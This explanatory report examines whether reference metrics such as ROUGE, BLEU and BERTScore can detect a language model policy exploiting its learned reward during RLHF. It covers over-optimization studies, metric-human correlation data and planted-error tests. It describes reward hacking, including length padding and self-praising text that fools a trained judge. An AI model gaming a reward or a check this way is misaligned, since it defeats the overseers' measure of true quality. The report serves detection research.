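# Can reference metrics reveal that a model is exploiting its learned reward?

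## Learned rewards, reference metrics and what a detector must do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgments of text. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will choose, and the language model is then trained to produce text that the second model scores highly. The score is only an estimate of what people want. A language model can raise it by writing better or by producing more of the kinds of text that the second model overrates, and the score alone does not show which has happened.

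Reference metrics, an older way of scoring text, need no model of human preferences. A program measures how much the output has in common with a stored reference text, usually written by a person. Translation and summarization researchers have relied on these metrics since the early 2000s because they take very little computation. They also seem like a natural check on a learned score, since something may have gone wrong if the learned score rises while similarity to good human answers falls. Whether that inference is sound depends on what each score measures.

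### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the *policy*. It is written $\pi(y \mid x)$ and gives the probability of each output $y$ for a prompt $x$. The *learned reward* $r_\theta(x,y)$ is a model, usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, that takes the prompt and the output and returns a single number.

People find it hard to say what number a summary deserves, and much easier to say which of two summaries is better. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests, connects the two. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, the probability that a person chooses output $y_c$ over output $y_r$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

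$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

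over the dataset $D$ of comparisons. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who used this loss to train OpenAI's summarizer of Reddit posts, shifted their rewards so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own, only in comparison with other outputs.

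The policy then trains to raise the reward, under a penalty for moving away from the model it started as, $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence), the average over the policy's own outputs of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)]$. It is zero when the policy is identical to $\pi_0$, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing and to keep its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores deserve some trust.

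This protection weakens as $\beta$ gets smaller. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates the objective's exact solution, in which the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reward overrates an output by one point. At $\beta = 1$, that output gets 2.7 times the weight it would have had with a correct score, and at $\beta = 0.1$, about 22,000 times.

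There is a simpler way to optimize against a reward, with no training at all. In *best-of-N* sampling the starting model produces $n$ outputs and the reward picks the highest-scoring one. The KL distance of this procedure has a standard formula, and the derivation is short. Give each output a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, the share of the starting model's outputs that score no higher. A single draw has $u$ spread evenly over that range, and the best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so

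$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to about 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. The derivation assumes that the same output almost never turns up twice. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is, in general, an upper bound. If a model has only two possible answers, each equally likely, the true distance is at most $\log 2$, about 0.69, however many draws one takes. The formula is usually close for summaries and other long outputs, but it can be far too high for one-word answers.

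### Exploitation and over-optimization

*Exploitation*, also known as reward hacking, means raising the learned reward through its errors, without making the text better. These errors can be simple. Stiennon and colleagues tested two reward models on pairs in which one summary was meant to be worse. In one test, they added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller model scored the original summary above the altered one only 34% of the time. The larger model did better on that test, but in about four cases out of ten it scored a post's title pasted twice above the title pasted once. It also tended to favour longer summaries. When a human edit shortened a summary, the model preferred the edited version less often than other people did.

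*Over-optimization* is the stage at which further optimization still raises the learned reward while true quality falls. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same book, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas an over-optimized policy scores higher on the learned reward and can do so on new prompts too. Testing on held-out prompts, the usual check for overfitting, will therefore not expose over-optimization unless a measure other than the learned reward is used for scoring.

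Measuring over-optimization takes a great many quality judgments, which are expensive when people supply them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a stand-in. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, played the part of the human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers optimized against a small model and scored the results with the gold one. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL distance, they found that the gold score followed

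$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separate constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the two methods (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty weight above). The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. A little calculus locates the turning points. For best-of-N the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning (RL) the peak lies at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the decline after it is gentler because a logarithm grows slowly.

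Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they tested it at up to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve is less certain near the start, where the formula has an infinite slope, and they doubt that it holds there. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they allowed more optimization before quality began to fall.

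In the same experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further in KL distance than best-of-N did, both while improving the text and while making it worse. A distance of 10 nats might therefore be far past the peak for best-of-N but well short of it for reinforcement learning, so KL distance alone is a poor way to detect when quality starts to fall.

The other result concerns the gap between learned reward and true quality, which can widen for a long time before quality falls. Suppose that the learned reward equals true quality $X$ plus independent random noise $Z$, both bell-shaped with mean zero. Among outputs with learned reward $\hat{x}$, expected quality is then

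$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If noise and quality vary equally, half of every gain in reward is real and half is noise, so quality never falls. Gao and colleagues did see quality fall, which they attribute mostly to outputs moving outside the range in which the reward model had learned anything. Their example is a reward model that learns "longer is better" from answers of ordinary length and keeps applying the rule to very long ones. It is normal for reward to rise faster than quality, so a detector has to catch the fall in quality, preferably early.

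The gold model is an imperfect substitute for human judges. It is itself a reward model and may miss some of the same errors as the small ones, in which case the experiments understate the problem. Its labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike people's. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the setup with openly available models and again found over-optimization, both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues had already found a rise and fall with human judges. The general shape of the curves therefore looks solid, though the constants will differ from one system to the next.

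### Scores against a reference text

This report examines *fixed* measures, meaning that the references and the scoring rule do not change during training and nobody optimizes the policy on them. A score used in the training loop is no longer fixed in this sense, whatever its formula.

Most of the common ones are *overlap metrics*, which count shared words, word sequences or characters. A sequence of $N$ consecutive words is an n-gram of length $N$ (a bigram if $N = 2$). Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, defined the family of scores that became standard for summaries. ROUGE-N is the share of the references' n-grams that also occur in the output:

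$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{S\in\text{references}}\;\sum_{g\in S}\text{Count}_{\text{match}}(g)}{\sum_{S\in\text{references}}\;\sum_{g\in S}\text{Count}(g)}$$

This is a recall measure, so it measures how much of the reference the output recovers and does not penalize extra words. Many researchers now report the F1 score instead, $2PR/(P+R)$, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference. The difference matters a good deal for detecting exploitation.

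ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of $m$ words and an output of $k$ words, recall is $\text{LCS}/m$, precision is $\text{LCS}/k$, and with equal weight on both

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\,\text{LCS}}{m+k}$$

In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-L gives "police kill the gunman" 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" 0.5, but ROUGE-2 scores them equally because each shares one bigram with the reference.

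BLEU, the older standard for translation, starts from precision. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, count the n-grams of the output that occur in a reference, for lengths one to four, and combine the four precisions $p_1,\dots,p_4$:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac14\sum_{N=1}^{4}\log p_N\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c > \ell\\ e^{\,1-\ell/c} & \text{if } c \le \ell\end{cases}$$

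Here $c$ is the total length of the outputs and $\ell$ that of the closest references. The brevity penalty BP prevents a very short output from scoring well just because its precision is perfect. A second safeguard limits how many times a repeated word can count as a match. If no reference contains "the" more than twice, an output of seven repetitions of "the" has a single-word precision of 2/7 rather than 7/7. BLEU was therefore designed from the beginning to resist some forms of gaming. Papineni and colleagues also warned that BLEU has to agree with human judgments only on average over a whole test set. For example, "East Asian economy" is penalized heavily if every reference reads "economy of East Asia".

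*Embedding-similarity metrics* try to give credit for such rewordings. BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, introduced, uses a pretrained language model to turn every token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on its context. Each token is then paired with the most similar token in the other text. With unit-length vectors $\mathbf{s}_i$ for the reference $s$ and $\mathbf{y}_j$ for the output $y$,

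$$R = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\mathbf{s}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,\mathbf{s}_i^{\top}\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Zhang and colleagues point out that, for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore, their metric, is meant to avoid this sort of mistake. Raw BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range, so they proposed an optional rescaling that puts pairs of random sentences near zero. A drop of a few hundredths can look quite different depending on whether the scores have been rescaled.

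Four other metrics recur in this literature. METEOR matches single words and also accepts shared stems, synonyms and paraphrases from a stored list. chrF compares sequences of characters, so it penalizes differences in word endings less. BLEURT is a BERT-based model fitted to human ratings of text, and *QAScore (2022)* describes it as a response to BLEU's sometimes poor correlation with human judgment. COMET is a neural model fitted to human ratings of translations, and in its usual form it reads the source sentence as well as the output and the reference. BLEURT and COMET are *trained metrics*. Like learned rewards, they are fitted to human judgments, and they become learned rewards when someone optimizes a system against them.

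### What a useful detector needs

This invented example shows how an overlap score behaves by scoring four possible outputs against the seven-word reference "the committee delayed the vote until March".

| Output | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the committee delayed the vote until May | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| the committee delayed the vote until March, an important and deeply consequential decision | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
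| lawmakers postponed the ballot to March | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0 |
| unrelated words, repeated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first output shares six of its seven words with the reference, so precision and recall are both 6/7. The second contains the whole reference but is thirteen words long, so recall is 1 and precision is 7/13. The third shares only "the" and "March" with the reference. It is the only one of the four that a careful editor would be happy to print, but ROUGE-2 scores it the same as gibberish.

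A useful detector's score has to change when quality falls. The ROUGE-1 F1 score does this when the output is gibberish and, to a lesser degree, when it is padded. It hardly changes when the output gives the wrong month, because a factual error can be a single word long.

The metric also must not drop when quality rises. Faithful paraphrases lower the score, and averaging over a test set does not fix this. If a policy's outputs all match their references exactly, and every reference is like this one, the average starts at 1. It falls to 0.86 if one output in seven degenerates into gibberish, if every output names the wrong month, or if about a fifth of the outputs become faithful paraphrases. The same average can therefore result from a partial breakdown, a wholesale loss of accuracy or a harmless change of style. There is some reason to expect harmless drops to be common. Stiennon and colleagues,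 for instance, began with a model trained to imitate reference summaries, and almost any movement away from such a starting point is likely to reduce overlap, whether the new summaries are better or worse.

Finally, the detector must not share the reward's errors. Suppose the learned reward overrates length, as the one for Reddit summaries did, and the policy learns to pad. ROUGE-1 recall gives the padded sentence a perfect score, so it would repeat the reward's mistake. ROUGE-1 F1, computed from the same words, drops to 0.70. Coste and colleagues offer some evidence that even partly separate errors help. They trained five reward models on the same data, differing only in their random seeds, and used best-of-N sampling to rank each output by the lowest of its five scores. Over-optimization disappeared, even with a quarter of the labels flipped. Ranking by the average score did not prevent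 it when the labels were noisy, since one badly mistaken model can still raise the average.

These requirements conflict. Trained metrics should handle the paraphrase better because they learn from human ratings, but a learned reward also comes from human judgments, so both may overrate the same fluent, confident or long-winded text. Word-counting metrics have much less in common with a learned reward, but they raise more false alarms.

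## How closely summarization metrics follow human judgment

To evaluate a summarization metric, researchers have people rate summaries from several systems, score the same summaries with the metric, and calculate the correlation between the ratings and the scores. Many of these studies use CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with short human-written highlights that serve as the reference summaries. The correlation depends a good deal on which summaries are included.

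### Whole systems and single summaries

Suppose that $N$ systems each summarize the same $M$ articles. Write $x_{ij}$ for the metric's score of system $i$'s summary of article $j$, and $z_{ij}$ for the human rating. There are two common ways to correlate them:

$$r_{\text{sys}} = \text{Corr}_i\Big(\tfrac1M\sum_j x_{ij},\; \tfrac1M\sum_j z_{ij}\Big), \qquad r_{\text{sum}} = \frac1M\sum_j \text{Corr}_i\big(x_{ij},\, z_{ij}\big)$$

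System-level agreement, $r_{\text{sys}}$, measures how closely a metric's ranking of systems matches the human ranking when each system's scores are averaged. Segment-level agreement, $r_{\text{sum}}$, measures the same match among competing summaries of one article, then averages the results over articles. System-level agreement is the relevant measure for comparing a policy before and after training. Best-of-N sampling requires segment-level agreement because it picks among outputs for one prompt.

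The usual coefficient is Kendall's $\tau$. If there are no ties, it is the share of pairs that the metric and the judges rank the same way minus the share they rank differently. Pairwise accuracy is then $(1+\tau)/2$, so a $\tau$ of 0.5 means that the metric orders 75% of pairs the way the judges do, and a $\tau$ of 0 means 50%, which is chance.

A metric can do well at comparing single summaries and badly at comparing systems' averages, or the reverse, because different errors matter at each level. In this invented example, the quality of single summaries has a standard deviation of 1 around each system's average, the systems' averages differ much less (0.1), and there are 10,000 articles. Metric A gives every system a fixed bonus or penalty for its style. Metric B has no such bias but is very noisy.

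| Metric | Error added to true quality | Segment-level correlation | System-level correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fixed for each system, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| B | random for each summary, standard deviation 3 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

Averaging over many summaries removes a metric's random error but not its fixed error. This is a problem when monitoring a policy during training, because training changes the style of all its summaries, and a larger test set will not cancel the metric's bias for or against that style.

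Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, studied MoverScore, a metric that measures how far one text's word embeddings would have to move to match another's. Among systems that copy sentences from the article, MoverScore's correlation with human scores was 0.74 when comparing summaries of the same article, but only 0.05 when comparing systems' overall scores.

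### Agreement by quality dimension

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed set of ratings. It covers summaries that 16 neural systems wrote of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the article supports the summary's facts), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (the choice of content).

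The human ratings were themselves shaky. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts began at 0.41, below the crowd workers' 0.49. The experts then went back over disputed scores, with one another's ratings in view, and reached 0.71. The crowd's average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts', so Fabbri and colleagues used only the experts to judge the metrics. These are the system-level values of $\tau$, computed with eleven reference summaries per article:

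| Score | Consistency | Relevance | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| BERTScore precision | −0.19 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Length of summary | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

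ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 look surprisingly good on factual consistency for metrics that don't use the article. The average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article (last row) predicts consistency better than either of them. Fabbri and colleagues think that the systems' heavy copying may explain the overlap metrics' success, since copied text is usually true to the article and often shares phrases with the reference. That link between consistency and overlap would not hold for a policy that states the facts in its own words.

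A single score also cannot track several qualities that change separately. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) compared human ratings across six text-generation tasks and found that most pairs of criteria had moderate or low correlations, below 0.5. None of the 25 metrics tested tracked all the criteria well for most tasks. If a policy becomes more fluent but less accurate, its reference score may stay steady and hide both changes.

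Improve-abs, one of the SummEval systems, was trained with reinforcement learning to write phrases that do not occur in the article. The experts gave it the lowest rating on every dimension: 2.28 for coherence, 3.27 for consistency, 3.65 for fluency and 3.15 for relevance. A baseline that copies the article's first three sentences got 4.16, 4.98, 4.94 and 4.14. Yet Improve-abs had the higher ROUGE-L (0.373 against 0.361) and the higher BERTScore (0.383 against 0.374), so anyone choosing between the two by either metric alone would have picked the system that the experts rated much lower. ROUGE-1 was practically level. Of the ROUGE variants, ROUGE-4 came closest to exposing the problem, with 0.057 for Improve-abs against 0.065 for the baseline.

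Bhandari and colleagues judged ROUGE more favorably. They collected summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 25 systems, 14 abstractive (writing new text) and 11 extractive (copying sentences). They broke each reference summary into short facts, about ten and a half on average, and asked four crowd workers which facts they could infer from the system's summary, rather than asking for a rating. ROUGE-2 did best at ranking systems overall. MoverScore, which had been among the best metrics on older data from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the human judgments on the extractive systems.

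However, the method favours ROUGE because both scores measure overlap with the reference. The human score is the share of the reference's facts that appear in the summary, and ROUGE recall is the share of its words. Adding three false statements to a summary doesn't lower this human score, while replacing the reference's facts with better-chosen ones lowers it a lot. These results show that ROUGE-2 is a decent measure of how much of the reference a summary covers, but not of everything people want from a summary.

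### How large a difference has to be

A correlation computed from 16 or 25 systems is a rough estimate. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew systems and articles at random from the data, allowing repeats, and recomputed the correlation each time. For ROUGE-2 on the SummEval ratings, the 95% interval for system-level $\tau$ ran from −0.09 to 0.84, which means ROUGE-2 might order anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs wrongly. They doubt that the true value lies at either extreme, but the data do little to narrow the range.

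Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of systems. Deutsch and colleagues computed confidence intervals for another metric on half of the SummEval data and checked them against the other half. Intervals that allowed only for different articles contained the second half's correlation 70% of the time, and allowing for different systems as well raised this to 98%. An optimized policy is a new system, and probably an unusual one, so a metric's agreement with human judgment on older systems is weak evidence that it will agree on the policy's summaries.

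Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) then looked at systems with nearly equal scores in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. In the recent papers they surveyed, the average reported improvement on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1 (on a scale of 100). They recomputed $\tau$ using only pairs of systems that close together, and it fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on the SummEval ratings and from 0.73 to 0.0 on Bhandari and colleagues' data. BERTScore held up better, with $\tau$ falling from 0.77 for all SummEval pairs to 0.42 for the fifth of pairs closest in BERTScore.

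Sixteen systems give only 120 pairs, so a fifth of the pairs is just 24, and the human ratings may not be precise enough to show which of two similar systems is better. The exact figures therefore deserve little trust. It seems safe to conclude that a fall of half a ROUGE point during training is almost uninformative, and that ROUGE usually ordered systems correctly when they were 5 to 10 points apart. Even this evidence comes from ordinary systems that had not been optimized against a learned reward.

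### Agreement among high-scoring summaries

Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, examined how metrics behave on summaries better than the ones people had rated. The standard human ratings at the time came from the 2008 and 2009 TAC competitions, and newer systems scored higher than most of the entries. Because this higher range had no human ratings, Peyrard compared the metrics with one another.

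The experiment used five metrics: ROUGE-2; ROUGE-L; ROUGE-WE, which counts similar words as matches; JS-2, which compares how often each bigram occurs; and S3, which is trained on human annotations. For each metric, a genetic algorithm searched for high-scoring summaries by repeatedly keeping and recombining the best candidates. This produced 160,523 summaries, with scores ranging from those of random summaries to near the maximum possible. Peyrard then kept only the summaries that beat LexRank, a standard baseline, on at least one metric, which left roughly 100 per topic. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between pairs of metrics.

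| Pair of metrics | All generated summaries | Human-rated TAC summaries | High-scoring summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 and JS-2 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-2 and S3 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-WE | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| ROUGE-L and JS-2 | 0.65 | 0.49 | −0.27 |

Metrics that had seemed almost interchangeable disagreed on high-scoring summaries. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L even ranked them in somewhat opposite orders. The existing human ratings could not show which metric was more accurate, because all five metrics agreed with people about equally on the TAC summaries ($\tau$ between 0.35 and 0.40). Two contradictory rankings cannot both match people's, so some of these metrics must differ greatly from human judgment in the high range.

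The genetic algorithm searched for text that scored high on one metric, roughly as reinforcement learning searches for outputs that score high on a learned reward. The other metrics then no longer confirmed the gains. If the same happens with a learned reward, a ROUGE score that stalls while the reward rises may mean only that the policy has reached a region where scores diverge anyway.

Some loss of correlation is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that people rank eight summaries from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), and a metric swaps each neighbouring pair:

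| Human rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric rank | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Of the 28 possible pairs, the metric gets 24 right and 4 wrong, so $\tau = (24-4)/28 = 0.71$. Among the best four summaries it gets 4 pairs right and 2 wrong, which gives 0.33, and for the best two $\tau$ is −1. The metric makes the same small mistakes everywhere. They matter more in a narrow range because the summaries are closer together. Statisticians call this range restriction. For an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, if the score is quality plus independent error,

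$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}}$$

A correlation of 0.8 drops to 0.41 when the spread of quality shrinks to a third and the error stays the same.

Peyrard had considered and rejected this explanation. The high-scoring summaries covered 38% of the full range of scores, compared with 35% for the human-rated ones, so their range was not narrower. There were also more high-scoring summaries per topic.

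Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*. They divided each document's summaries into three bands of equal width by average score across all the metrics. On TAC data, $\tau$ between BERTScore and ROUGE-2 was 0.66 over the full range, but 0.24 in the low band, 0.38 in the middle band and 0.33 in the top band. Results on CNN/DailyMail were similar. On this evidence, metrics disagree about summaries in any narrow band, whether the summaries are good or bad.

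The two studies selected summaries differently, which probably explains part of the conflict. Keeping summaries that do well on *at least one* metric removes those that do badly on all of them, which by itself lowers the correlations. If two unrelated metrics each give good scores to half of the summaries, dropping those that score badly on both changes the correlation from zero to −0.5. Some of Peyrard's negative values may come from this rule. Bhandari and colleagues avoided it by selecting on the average score, but they averaged only the statistically significant values of $\tau$, which tends to inflate the result. Their criticism is convincing about the general cause, but Peyrard's selection is closer to that of an optimized policy, whose outputs also come from a search for high values on one particular score.

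On either reading, a reference metric should be much better at catching a collapse than a gradual decline. A collapse takes the text out of the narrow band, and metrics agree well over wide ranges, but a policy that slips from very good to fairly good may stay inside the band. Evidence from human judgments of strong systems is mixed on how serious this problem is. In a study of 25 systems, Bhandari and colleagues found that ROUGE-2 still correlated highly with human judgments among the best abstractive systems, but no metric did when the top group included both abstractive and extractive systems. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE's agreement with human judgments dropped to about chance on summaries from their optimized policy.

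### Planted errors

One can test which mistakes a metric fails to detect by damaging good text in a known way and checking whether the score falls. Correlations do not provide this information. For ROUGE, one can work out some of the score changes by hand, starting, for example, with an output identical to a 50-word reference that has five ten-word sentences and no repeated words.

| Change to the output | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
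|---|---|---|---|
| One number or name is wrong | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| An added "not" reverses one statement | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| The five sentences come in reverse order | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| An invented ten-word sentence follows the rest | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fifteen separate words give way to good synonyms | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.70 |

As in the example of the committee's vote, harmless rewording lowers the scores far more than a false statement does. ROUGE-L depends heavily on word order when it treats the summary as one long string, as here, while ROUGE-1 ignores word order. The invented sentence lowers the scores, but a true and useful sentence missing from the reference would lower them by exactly as much. Comparison with a reference alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because only the article shows whether the added sentence is true.

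*Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) reports the same insensitivity to meaning in experiments that removed one word throughout a set of outputs. Removing "people" lowered BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE by less than 0.4 points each. Removing the article "a", which hardly affects the sense, lowered BLEU by 53.8%, METEOR by 17.9% and BERTScore by 12.9%, because "a" is so common.

Embedding-similarity metrics are also poor at detecting small factual errors. One wrong name among fifty words barely changes BERTScore's average, and names of the same kind may have similar vectors anyway. On text with replaced entities, *RoMe* (2022) reports near-zero correlations with human ratings: 0.07 to 0.11 for BERTScore and 0.04 to 0.06 for BLEU.

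Negation is easier to fix with targeted training. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) presents versions of BLEURT and a sentence-embedding model that were further trained on negated text. Both penalized negation far more than the originals, without losing their sensitivity to dropped or repeated words. Both still failed to detect swapped words, so training against one error does not necessarily carry over to others.

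Reference metrics can also miss damage to a summary, because real summaries rarely match their references. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged human-written CNN/DailyMail summaries and checked whether each metric's average score fell. Shuffling sentences lowered both ROUGE and BERTScore. Cutting off the end lowered BERTScore recall, but not ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L or BERTScore's precision and F1. For example, suppose a 50-word summary shares 22 words with a 50-word reference, 20 of them in its first 30 words. Its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.44. Cutting the last 20 words raises it to 0.50, because most of them were unmatched. BERTScore recall, however, failed to penalize copying the source. Someone who tracks precision and recall separately has a better chance of noticing either truncation or copying.

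He and colleagues also ran a test much closer to reward exploitation. It used UniEval, a trained metric that scores a summary from a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about it. They replaced each summary with a sentence that called itself a coherent, consistent and relevant summary but contained no information about the article. UniEval's overall score rose from 0.864 to 0.905, while ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 to 0.126. A detector needs this pattern, in which the learned score rises and the overlap metric falls on worthless text. ROUGE-L fell because the sentence had nothing to do with the article. A policy that exploits a reward through confident wording or extra length, while keeping to the subject, would be much harder to detect this way.

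Results vary so much with the kind of text that a metric that passed earlier tests may still fail on a given policy. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) measures a metric's accuracy in a particular context, using edits such as dropped words, negation and substituted names. A similar but simple precaution for summarization could be to plant known errors in the policy's own outputs at several points in training and check that the metric's score still changes.

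### Is BERTScore better than ROUGE here?

BERTScore has a better record than ROUGE on relevance. In Deutsch and colleagues' 2021 comparison, it was significantly better than every other metric at ranking individual summaries on the TAC data and the SummEval ratings. In their later study, its system-level $\tau$ with relevance was 0.77, compared with 0.45 for ROUGE. Fabbri and colleagues found almost no gap on the same ratings (0.43 for BERTScore and 0.41 for ROUGE-1), but they used eleven references per article, while the full test set has one. More references give an overlap metric like ROUGE more wordings to match, which may remove much of BERTScore's advantage.

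BERTScore does not always follow human judgment more closely than ROUGE. ROUGE-2 did better on Bhandari and colleagues' newer data, and BERTScore F1 had almost no relation to consistency ratings on SummEval. Like ROUGE-L, BERTScore also ranked Improve-abs above the copied opening sentences. It is therefore mainly useful for reducing false alarms when checking for exploitation. If ROUGE falls while BERTScore holds steady, rewording is a plausible explanation. Even if both hold steady, the policy may still be getting its facts wrong.

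### Reward models and metrics as one kind of object

The natural next step is to use a metric trained on human judgments of the error in question. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that such metrics and learned rewards are the same kind of thing used for different purposes, and that they share problems with misleading correlations and poor human data.

Two research communities study metrics and reward models separately. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10% of citations went to the other field, while nearly 40% of citations in reward-model papers went to other work on rewards. The keyword search behind these figures is crude, though the pattern was stable from year to year.

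Gehrmann tested general-purpose language models on SEAHORSE, a collection of over 100,000 human judgments of summaries in several languages. The models got the same instructions as the human raters and judged whether the source article supports the summary, a property known as attribution, in 7,793 test examples. Their correlation with the human answers was between 0.42 and 0.50. An older metric trained on SEAHORSE data reached 0.59.

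This test favored the trained metric, and newer judges may well close the gap. Gehrmann also notes that other researchers found language models ahead in similar tests. Still, the result supports using a specialized check for factual errors, which ROUGE and BERTScore handle badly. Unlike those metrics, such a check uses the source article.

In the same experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which come from different companies, gave the same answer 89% of the time, whereas human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models rely on similar features of the text. If so, a judge from one company may repeat the errors of a reward model from another, and their agreement would be poor evidence that the text has improved.

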